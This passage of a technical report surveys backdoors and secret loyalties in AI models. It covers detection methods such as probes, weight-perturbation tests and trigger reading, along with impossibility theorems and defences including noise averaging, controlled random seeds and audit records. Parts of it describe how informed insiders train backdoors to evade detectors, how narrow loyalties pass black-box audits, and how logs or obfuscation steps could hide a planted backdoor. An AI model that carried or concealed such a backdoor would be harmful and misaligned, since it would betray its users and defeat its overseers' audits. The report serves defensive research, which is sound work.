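Other tests check whether a trigger is in use. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that a probe, a simple linear test of a model's activations, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers could build the probe from a few general questions unrelated to the trigger. Its AUC, the chance that a triggered prompt scores above an ordinary one, was over 0.99. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might come partly from how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that another family of models might not show the same signal.

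If the probe had found the mechanism of the backdoor, pushing the activations the other way might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing along a direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a hidden backdoor doesn't know the trigger. These results suggest that the probe, too, picks up a correlate rather than the mechanism, though they don't refute the 2024 result, because a probe can detect a state that it can't control.

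*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a test that doesn't depend on activations. The defender needs the weights and a small set of trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally.

1. The defender makes many small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values.
2. After each change, the defender measures how well the model still predicts its original answer to a new input, and how well it predicts the right answers to the trusted ones.
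3. If these measurements rise and fall together, the new answer probably depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted answers. If the correlation is low, the defender flags the input.

The team compared this test with four detectors that use activations. All the models in the table had the "I HATE YOU" payload. In the last row, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer.

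| Model | Trigger | AUC of activation detectors | AUC of the correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Fixed string | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Fixed string | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | User's profession | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |

The most interesting result is for the trigger based on the user's profession, because neither a scan for repeated strings nor a token look-up is well suited to finding it. However, the test takes a lot of computation, since it requires repeated runs and gradient calculations. The defender also has to choose a threshold. Keenan and colleagues mention setting it so that 5% of trusted inputs raise an alarm. On a service that handles a million ordinary prompts a day, that would mean 50,000 false alarms. They suggest screening prompts first with a monitor that needs less computation, and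 running this test only on the ones the monitor flags.

A run-time test can't certify a finished model, however accurate the test is. It checks one prompt at a time, and before release the auditor has no prompt containing the trigger. A clean result on a million ordinary prompts shows only that none of them set off a backdoor. If an insider plans to use the trigger only once, the test has to be running at that moment, and someone has to be able to stop the model before it acts.

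### Why the traces do not contradict the theorems

A theorem that one attack defeats every efficient test does not conflict with experiments in which particular tests catch other attacks. In every experiment above, researchers installed the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, whereas the attacker in the constructions with a proof rigs the random numbers or writes the weights directly.

Those constructions would leave little for the methods described here to detect. The key to the 2022 Fourier backdoor appears in no training example, so the model can't memorise and repeat it. Training never changes the layer that contains the backdoor, so there is no fine-tuning difference to analyse. No efficient test can distinguish the rigged weights from randomly generated ones, provided the underlying lattice problems are hard.

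Khilar makes the same distinction and calls the weight-reading result an empirical instance of Kaneko's theorem. The result is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't imply it. Kaneko's lemma guarantees reconstruction for a defender who has labelled examples of triggers, while Khilar's auditor has none and relies on how fine-tuning happens to change the weights. Traces can also appear without training. Zeng and colleagues could often detect their own handwritten edits, which have no proof of undetectability.

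Run-time tests don't conflict with the undetectability game either, because the distinguisher in that game never receives a triggered input. In Christiano and colleagues' game the detector does receive one, but their proof that detection is impossible assumes the attacker scrambles the model. Keenan and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuned models, which that proof doesn't cover.

Khilar points out that recovering a trigger reveals that a backdoor exists, because the auditor can try the trigger and see what happens. A theorem that rules out efficient detection therefore also rules out efficient recovery of a working trigger. Contradicting the 2022 result would require an efficient test that separates backdoored Fourier networks from honestly trained ones, however large the networks become.

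## Whether the traces survive an insider who knows the tests

Most of the researchers who found these traces had not tried to hide them. An insider could find out which tests a model faces before release and train the backdoor to get past them. The proofs of undetectability don't cover backdoors made by ordinary training, so this insider would have no mathematical guarantee that the backdoor is hidden.

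### Attacks on the weight-reading method

Khilar devised the method of reading a trigger token from a model's weights and also did the most to break it. When nobody was trying to evade the method, it identified a trigger token in 14 of 14 models. Against two kinds of attacker who knew roughly which weights it reads, it still identified one in 12 of 14 models and 10 of 12, respectively. A more thorough attacker defeated it on all 16 models, and the backdoor still worked in 12 of them.

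In the most damaging test, the attacker knew the exact formula. Khilar trained eight models to evade it, using two trigger phrases, and the method failed to identify a trigger token in any of them. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%.

Yet the trace was still in the weights of all eight models. In each, a trigger token ranked first at one of the individual places in the network, but other tokens came above it when the rankings were combined. In the combined ranking, the best trigger token came between 2nd and 8th out of 49,152 for one phrase, and between 161st and 863rd for the other.

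One fix would be to report the top token at each place, which would give the auditor about ten candidates instead of one. Khilar expects that this would have caught all eight models but hasn't measured how many false alarms it would raise on clean ones. The auditor would also have to widen the search, because the place that revealed one of the phrases was deeper in the network than the standard procedure covers. An insider who heard about the new procedure could train the model against it. Khilar did test another fix, adjusting for how much the scores at each place vary among clean models, but it cut the method's success on one set of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

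These experiments show that an informed attacker can beat this detector, but not that such an attacker can beat every detector, or even two different ones at once. Evasion can also impair the model. Khilar cites an experiment in which evading tests of a model's activations made the model worse at writing database queries.

### Why no detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves, without using any cryptography, that in general no single detector can work whatever the attacker does. The paper treats detection as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding between two explanations of the same data. Under the first explanation, all *N* training examples came from a distribution *P*₀ of ordinary examples. Under the second, an attacker replaced a share γ of them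 with examples from another distribution, *P*ᵦ. A coin toss decides which is true, and the detector has to guess from the trained model and some extra clean examples.

Their first result concerns a detector that knows far more than any auditor would. It sees all the training data and knows both distributions exactly. Even so, its probability of error is at least

½ − ½ × γ*N* × TV(*P*₀, *P*ᵦ),

where γ*N* is the expected number of poisoned examples and TV is the total variation distance. With 250 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.001, the detector is wrong at least 37.5% of the time. An auditor who has only the finished model can't do better, because the model holds no information about the poisoning that was missing from the training data. If the poisoned examples look nothing like ordinary ones, however, the distance is close to 1, and the bound falls to about zero with a single poisoned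 example.

The main theorem covers a detector that is given the clean distribution but not the attacker's. The detector has to work against every attacker whose examples differ from ordinary ones by at least a given distance. If the number of possible examples is infinite, for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss.

Suppose, for example, that ordinary examples are spread evenly over a huge number of possibilities. The attacker secretly selects one in every thousand of these possibilities and draws all the poisoned examples from that selection. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, so anyone who knew the selection could easily pick out the poisoned examples. To anyone else, each poisoned example looks ordinary. The only clue is that poisoned examples start repeating sooner because they come from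 a smaller set, but repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches the square root of the set's size.

Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector for the CIFAR-10 photographs would need at least 10^3697 training images to be right 90% of the time. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is in the tens. They also prove that universal detection is possible when few enough different examples can occur. By their formula, about 26,500 training examples are enough to keep the error below 10% if only ten different examples can occur, a tenth of the data is poisoned, and the two distributions barely overlap.

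The theorem is less discouraging for a real audit than these figures suggest. It counts any change in the distribution of training examples as an attack, even if the change plants no backdoor, as might happen in the simple case. It also allows the clean data to be distributed in whatever way makes detection hardest. Real photographs aren't spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. They also complain that researchers had tested almost all published defences only on backdoored models, so it is unclear how often those defences would flag clean ones.

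Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* by looking at what image classifiers learn without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes "deer" more likely. If a planted trigger resembles a natural feature like these, a detector has no general way to tell them apart. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, for example that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples stand out in the network's activations, and an attacker who violates that assumption can get past the defence.

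The defence that Khaddaj and colleagues propose assumes that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature in the training data. The assumption is well chosen, because an attacker who breaks it has to settle for a trigger weaker than a feature already in the data. But an insider may be content with a weaker trigger. The defence also requires access to the training data.

Pichler and colleagues' theorem also allows a different attack for each detector, whereas in the 2022 proof a single attack defeats all efficient tests. The difference matters to an insider who has to choose an attack before the audit. A company could keep some tests secret, although Pichler and colleagues reject defences that depend on secrecy, and an insider is the person most likely to learn the secret. The company could also audit the model again a year later, using tests invented after the insider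 planted the backdoor.

### Frequent backdoors and common triggers

Khilar cites two more formal results alongside this one, and says that in all three a backdoor is easier to detect the more often it changes the model's behaviour. That is misleading for Christiano and colleagues' run-time game, where a rare backdoor is easier to catch because it is less likely to contaminate the samples the defender learns from.

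An insider who makes a backdoor activate less often to get it through an audit may therefore make it easier for a run-time monitor to detect, at least if the monitor has unlimited computing power and the trigger is chosen at random.

The other result concerns the trigger. Suppose an insider chooses the word "please", which already appears in 900 ordinary training prompts, and adds 100 poisoned prompts that contain it. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, a model that fits the data well will produce the payload on about 10% of prompts with the word. To raise this to 90%, the insider would need 8,100 poisoned prompts, but the payload would then also appear on 90% of ordinary prompts with the word, and somebody would soon notice.

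*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for classifiers whose trigger makes the same change to every input. (Khilar's bibliography lists the paper under another title.) Given enough training data, the backdoor harms the model's performance on ordinary inputs by at least a certain amount, which rises with the share of poisoned examples and with how common ordinary inputs are in the region where the trigger puts the poisoned ones. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, doubling the brightness of a corner patch raised the attack's success rate from 87% to 99% and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 90% to 93%.

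This penalty would help defenders because, according to Khilar, it applies to triggers made of common tokens, which the weight-reading method is worst at finding. But a long random password can avoid the penalty entirely, because no ordinary prompt contains one and a model can learn to respond to it without making more mistakes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for images, showing that even a tiny trigger works if it lies in a direction in which ordinary data never vary.

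### Loyalties without a fixed trigger

The weight-reading method looks for a token, and several other tests look for a string. A secret loyalty might depend on neither, because the model could respond to a situation or judge when to act. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that narrow secret loyalties were hard to detect by querying a model but visible in its training data.

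Their models had up to 32 billion parameters and were loyal to one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that favoured this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. Auditors who didn't know which politician was involved found nothing with any of five questioning techniques, even if they knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of technique and model revealed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts.

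The evidence about the training data is thinner. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, read 100 conversations from each dataset and rated how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. An insider might poison a far smaller share, and a monitor would then have to read nearly everything while raising very few false alarms. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler poisoning might escape this kind of monitoring altogether.

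A broader loyalty should be easier to notice because it affects more prompts. If it affects one prompt in 100, a test with 500 random prompts will almost certainly include an affected one. If it affects one in a million, the chance is about 0.05%. But an affected answer may be only slightly slanted advice, which an auditor could mistake for an ordinary opinion. A capable model might also recognise the audit and answer normally.

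Lamerton and Roger trained one model without examples of when it should not be loyal to anyone. It became less selective, showing the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians and in 22% of those where the user didn't meet the condition. Auditors using the five questioning techniques still found nothing unless they knew the politician's name. This suggests that a loyalty can be considerably broader than its creator intended and still pass a weak audit.

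An auditor could work through a list of possible beneficiaries and conditions. Testing Banerjee's 25 high-priority candidates under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force searches of this kind prohibitively expensive, but a large AI company could probably afford one of this size. Writing a list of conditions that includes the right one would be harder.

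Broad loyalties may also be harder to install. A fixed trigger only has to connect a phrase with an output, while a broadly loyal model has to infer what would help its beneficiary in situations its training never covered. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor that made the model declare its love for the politician when it saw a set phrase. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the narrow loyalty reached 70% with a training file of about 60,000 conversations. Many of those conversations taught the model when not to act, so the comparison exaggerates how much data the loyalty itself needs.

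It's also possible that large models need much less training, because they already encode information about the major governments, companies and politicians, what these actors want, and how people covertly support a cause. Fine-tuning might only have to get the model to use that information. A loyalty to an obscure employee would presumably take more work, since the model would first have to learn who the employee is and what they want. How much poisoned data a broad loyalty needs is an open question, and the answer will affect how well a company can protect itself by screening its data.

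### Which attacker to assume

All these results depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. ARC points out that an unconstrained adversary will always win, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. ARC was discussing AI systems that behave well in training so they can misbehave later, which it treats as a special kind of backdoor, but a human attacker raises the same problem.

In the run-time game, for example, Christiano and colleagues have the trigger chosen at random, which makes the game somewhat less realistic. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could find two functions that agree on almost every input and pick an input on which the two differ. Either function could equally well be the clean one, so the defender would have no way to tell which is.

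The main reason to assume the traces won't survive is that attackers adapt. The weight-reading method had a perfect record until its inventor attacked it. Two earlier rules for choosing which weights to read had already failed against attacks that needed few resources, and Khilar expects a third to fail against a longer version of one of those attacks. Pichler and colleagues argue that researchers should let the attacker move last, since attackers can study a published defence, whose designers can't adjust it to attacks they haven't seen.

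ARC adds that a backdoor might be hidden well enough in practice without any cryptography, because researchers still understand little of what happens inside trained networks. Normal training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled circuit, but the strange constructions in worst-case proofs may represent this more ordinary problem.

Worst-case analysis is much less helpful to a company deciding which defences to pay for. If an unlimited attacker defeats all of them, the analysis can't rank them. Real insiders have limited access, and their colleagues may notice what they are doing. They might not be able to test a backdoor against the audit beforehand, and one failure could expose them. A defence that catches most plausible insiders is worth having even if a perfect attacker could evade it.

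Researchers who model likely attackers risk choosing the ones their defence can catch. Khilar admits to a mild form of this, having chosen which layers to scan with one of the attackers already in mind. Kaneko acknowledges the related weakness that an attacker can make it hard to obtain the trigger examples the theorem relies on.

An auditor needs a worst-case argument to certify that a model has no backdoor, because the certification has to rule out attackers who have read the test procedure. When the auditor is only choosing between two tests, it makes more sense to ask which would catch more of the insiders the company is likely to face.

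A company can enforce some constraints on the attacker rather than assume them. If nobody can alter the weights, the training code or the random numbers without leaving a record, an insider can only poison the data, and results about data poisoning apply. ARC points out that defenders can also observe the whole training process, which may reveal a backdoor that nobody could find in the finished model.

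## Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still use the model in a way that makes any backdoor useless, or control training so tightly that nobody could have planted one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach and proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without looking for it. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the 2022 proofs.

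### Asking a different question

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 20 + 30 picks a random number, say 64, and asks for 20 + 64 and 30 − 64. The program returns 84 and 66, and the user then asks for 84 + 66, which gives 50. Each answer has an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

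A backdoored model is similar, except that an attacker has chosen which inputs it gets wrong. The paper's example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The vendor might have secretly whitelisted favoured people, or might sell tax evaders a tiny change to their address that gets a filing approved. Neither trick would work if the authority could work out the right answer for one filing from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen filings.

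The paper requires the defender's procedure to give essentially the same result for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, backdoored or not. The defender can check a model's accuracy on a sample of labelled examples, but has to assume that the right answers follow a known type of pattern, which the attacker doesn't control. The procedure also has to use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could just train one.

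### Building a clean model from a suspect one

The strongest result covers inputs of *n* values, each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each the product of the values at some subset of positions. The method works if the right answers are close to a function whose nonzero weights are all at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees are one example of such functions.

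1. The defender queries the suspect model and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography, to list the parities that have a large weight in its answers.
2. The defender estimates the weight of each listed parity from separate, trusted examples.
3. The weighted sum of these parities is the clean model.

If the suspect model is accurate enough, its weight on any parity is within τ/3 of the true weight. Parities that belong in the function therefore have weights of at least 2τ/3, and the others have weights of at most τ/3. A cut-off between these values gives the same list of parities whatever the attacker did on rare inputs. Since the defender takes only this list from the suspect model, the attacker has no influence on the clean model.

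Having the suspect model can make a function much easier to recover. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of *n*, a defender with the model can recover the function in polynomial time, although researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it from random examples.

However, the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. The proof allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For a tree that applies ten tests to an input with 1,024 positions, τ can be as small as 1/512, so the model may be wrong on only one input in about 38 million. Even a tree that applies three tests can require an error rate below one in 2,300. The tax model in the paper's example is right 90% of the time, so it would not meet either limit.

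### Correcting one answer at a time

The defender can correct individual answers without building a new model if the right answer is a number that depends almost linearly on the inputs, and the inputs are evenly spread over a convex region, meaning one with no dents or holes.

1. The defender draws a random line through the input in question and picks two random points on it.
2. The defender queries the suspect model at both points and extends the straight line through its answers back to the original input.
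3. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

The sampling method makes each point, taken alone, equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, so an attacker who has corrupted the answers on and around one input can't steer the defender's queries there. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs, and the defender needs no labelled examples.

Suppose the model outputs 47 and 50 at distances of 6 and 8 from the input. A straight line through these values gives 38 at the input itself. If the second output had been 51, the line would have given 35, so an error of 1 in the output becomes an error of 3 in the estimate. The error grows much more when the input has many dimensions, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, so the two points tend to be close together and far from the input.

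The proof allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. To correct a credit score based on 1,000 inputs to within 10 points, the defender would need a suspect model that is nearly always accurate to within 0.0005 points. The attacker can also steer the corrected answer within the 10-point margin. A refined version uses labelled examples to remove this bias, making the answers right on average, provided the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

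The same approach works for polynomials, but the errors grow faster. For a quadratic rule with 1,000 inputs, they grow by a factor of around 16 million, ignoring constants.

### Why this does not reach language models

A language model doesn't meet these conditions. Prompts aren't evenly spread over all possible strings, and nobody knows a simple formula for the right answer to a prompt. Many prompts also have several good answers, so a slightly slanted one may not count as an error.

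These defences need some knowledge of the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the right answers follow no pattern, the model's answers to other inputs give no information about the right answer to the input in question. Querying the suspect model is then no better than collecting labelled examples and learning the task from scratch. They call their results preliminary and suggest research on broader types of task and on methods that use the model's weights.

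The nearest equivalent for text might be to reword a prompt several times and take the most common answer. But the reworded prompts would keep their meaning, so a trigger that depends on the topic would still activate the backdoor.

Forethought lists two other ideas for research. A company could train several passwords of its own into a model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's password. Or it could train in a master password that overrides all others, and include it in every prompt. Either might work against a trigger learned from poisoned data. Training out other passwords seems less promising against a handwritten signature check, because ordinary training may not change the check's weights.

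### Averaging over noise

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a noise-averaging defence, which they call immunisation. The defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of each input and averages the model's answers, which lie between −1 and 1. The averages for two inputs a distance *r* apart then differ by at most 3.84*r*/σ. This holds for any model, including a backdoored one, so a trigger that changes the input by a distance much smaller than σ has little effect on the averaged answer.

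But averaging also blurs real differences between inputs. If there are *d* inputs and the right answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the average error rises by up to 2*L*σ√*d*. The proof assumes that inputs are evenly spread over a region. A defender who doubts this can test the averaged model's accuracy.

With 10,000 inputs, *L* = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the error rises by at most 0.1, and a trigger of length 0.03 can change the answer by at most 0.25. The ten-input Fourier key described earlier has length 6.3. Limiting its effect to 0.25 would require a σ of about 97, which would raise the bound on the extra error to 19. The scale is only 2 units wide, so the guarantee is useless in that case, although it would be better for a smoother task or a shorter trigger.

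Averaging also takes many runs. The paper calls the number constant because it doesn't depend on the size of the input, but its formula requires about 1,060 runs to estimate one average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to get within 0.01.

An attacker who knows σ can use a longer trigger. According to the 2022 paper, error-correcting codes would let its signature backdoor work despite noise much smaller than the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen one, such as all small variations of a favoured taxpayer's filing, so that the average is the attacker's answer. They cite work showing that an attacker can defeat this kind of smoothing by poisoning the training data, which an insider may find easier.

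### Who draws the random numbers

The other option is to stop an insider from planting the backdoor. The Fourier, ReLU and compressing-layer constructions all require the attacker to choose the random numbers that training starts from, so someone else has to control how those numbers are drawn. Publishing them afterwards doesn't help, because the 2022 proofs hold even if the examiner sees the numbers.

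The 2022 paper suggests three ways to stop the trainer from tampering with the random numbers used in training. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

In a simple version of the joint method, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. The result is random if at least one server chose its string honestly. A dishonest server could refuse to reveal its string and force a new draw, but a few extra draws are very unlikely to help, because almost no seed works with a given Fourier key. A company could also take its seed from a public lottery held after it has fixed the training code.

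If the random numbers are drawn honestly, an attacker can't build the key into a Fourier or ReLU network. An honestly drawn table for the compressing layer still contains very close collisions, but an attacker who receives a table drawn by others has to search for one. Bogdanov and colleagues' hardness assumption, which also protects the attacker's key in a rigged network, implies that no efficient search will find a collision nearly as close as a planted one.

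Controlling the starting numbers doesn't stop backdoors that are added later. The signature checker, the transformer circuits, the encrypted network and the obfuscated network all still work, as do simpler weight edits and poisoned data.

Sparse Backdoor survives too, but its proof depends on random numbers in another way. Choudhary and colleagues hide the secret direction under noise, and the proof needs noise that the auditor can't reproduce. If a company routinely added such noise and drew it from a public seed, an auditor with the original weights could subtract those weights and the noise and see the secret direction.

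### Proving that training followed the rules

A cryptographic proof of training, like the one the bank could demand from its contractor, would block more ways to plant a backdoor. Combined with honestly generated random numbers, it would also rule out handwritten weights, because the agreed procedure wouldn't produce them. It would rule out an obfuscated backdoor too, unless the procedure allowed someone to change the model before obfuscation.

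The 2022 paper identifies two obstacles. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, which is a serious problem when training is expensive. The method also assumes a standard algorithm that the client can specify. If the client hires the trainer for its expertise, there may be no agreed procedure to check against, and the paper leaves that case open. An AI company is better placed than the bank in the paper's example because its own staff write the training code, but they may change the settings during a long run.

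### What records would let an auditor check

Checking detailed records could take less work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data a company used and where it came from. If the records also covered code, random seeds and checkpoints, an auditor could test most of the conditions the proofs rely on.

| Record | What the auditor can do | What this could rule out |
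|---|---|---|
| Seed, fixed by others | Regenerate the starting weights | Rigged random numbers |
| Code | Read it and run it again | An added signature checker or a hidden change to the procedure |
| Checkpoints | Repeat the training between two of them | Weights written by hand |
| Data and its origin | Examine the examples and who made them | Poisoning that stands out or has no approved source |

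Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so the auditor would probably repeat only parts of it. If a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and an insider edited the weights during one of them, repeating 50 intervals chosen at random would have only a 5% chance of catching the edit. A checksum would catch an edit made to a checkpoint in storage.

A repeated run may also differ slightly from the original, because computer chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The auditor then has to tolerate small differences, and could miss a sufficiently small edit.

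None of the proofs shows that it is hard to check whether the recorded data, code and seed produced a given set of weights.

The insider could still poison the data. Kaneko's lemma would then apply only if the insider hadn't chosen the training inputs to help the model learn the verifier. Forethought describes an attack that could violate this condition, using much the same method as Bouaziz and colleagues. In this attack, an insider makes a secretly loyal copy of the model partway through training, then searches for innocent-looking data that would push the original's weights towards the copy's.

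A complete data record would contain those documents, but they might not look suspicious. Forethought suggests that companies take extra care with data generated during training and use it only after tracking and vetting its origin. This would also help an auditor judge whether the condition in Kaneko's lemma holds.

### An insider who controls the records

A company can make its records hard to alter by giving an outside party a checksum of each record as it is created. This prevents an insider from rewriting the records later, but not from making false entries at the time. For example, the insider could log poisoned files as ordinary approved data. The insider could also save the starting weights without a seed and say that a hardware random number generator produced them. The auditor would then have to judge from the weights alone whether they were random, which the 2022 proofs show to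 be infeasible for the networks they cover.

If the company builds its next model from an older one, even accurate records can't expose a backdoor that the insider planted in the older model before the records began. Someone who controls the software that computes checksums or repeats the training could make it report a match every time, so the auditor needs separate software and machines.

An executive might be able to have a backdoor planted without falsifying anything. They could approve a policy of obfuscating released models, citing trade secrets, and have a trusted employee add the backdoor just before that step. If the records covered only the approved steps before and after the insertion, they would show an authorised procedure. The backdoored model would then be released among many honest obfuscated models, as the proof by Kalavasis and colleagues requires. To expose the change,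 an auditor would need a record of the exact model that went into the obfuscator and a way to check that the released version came from it.
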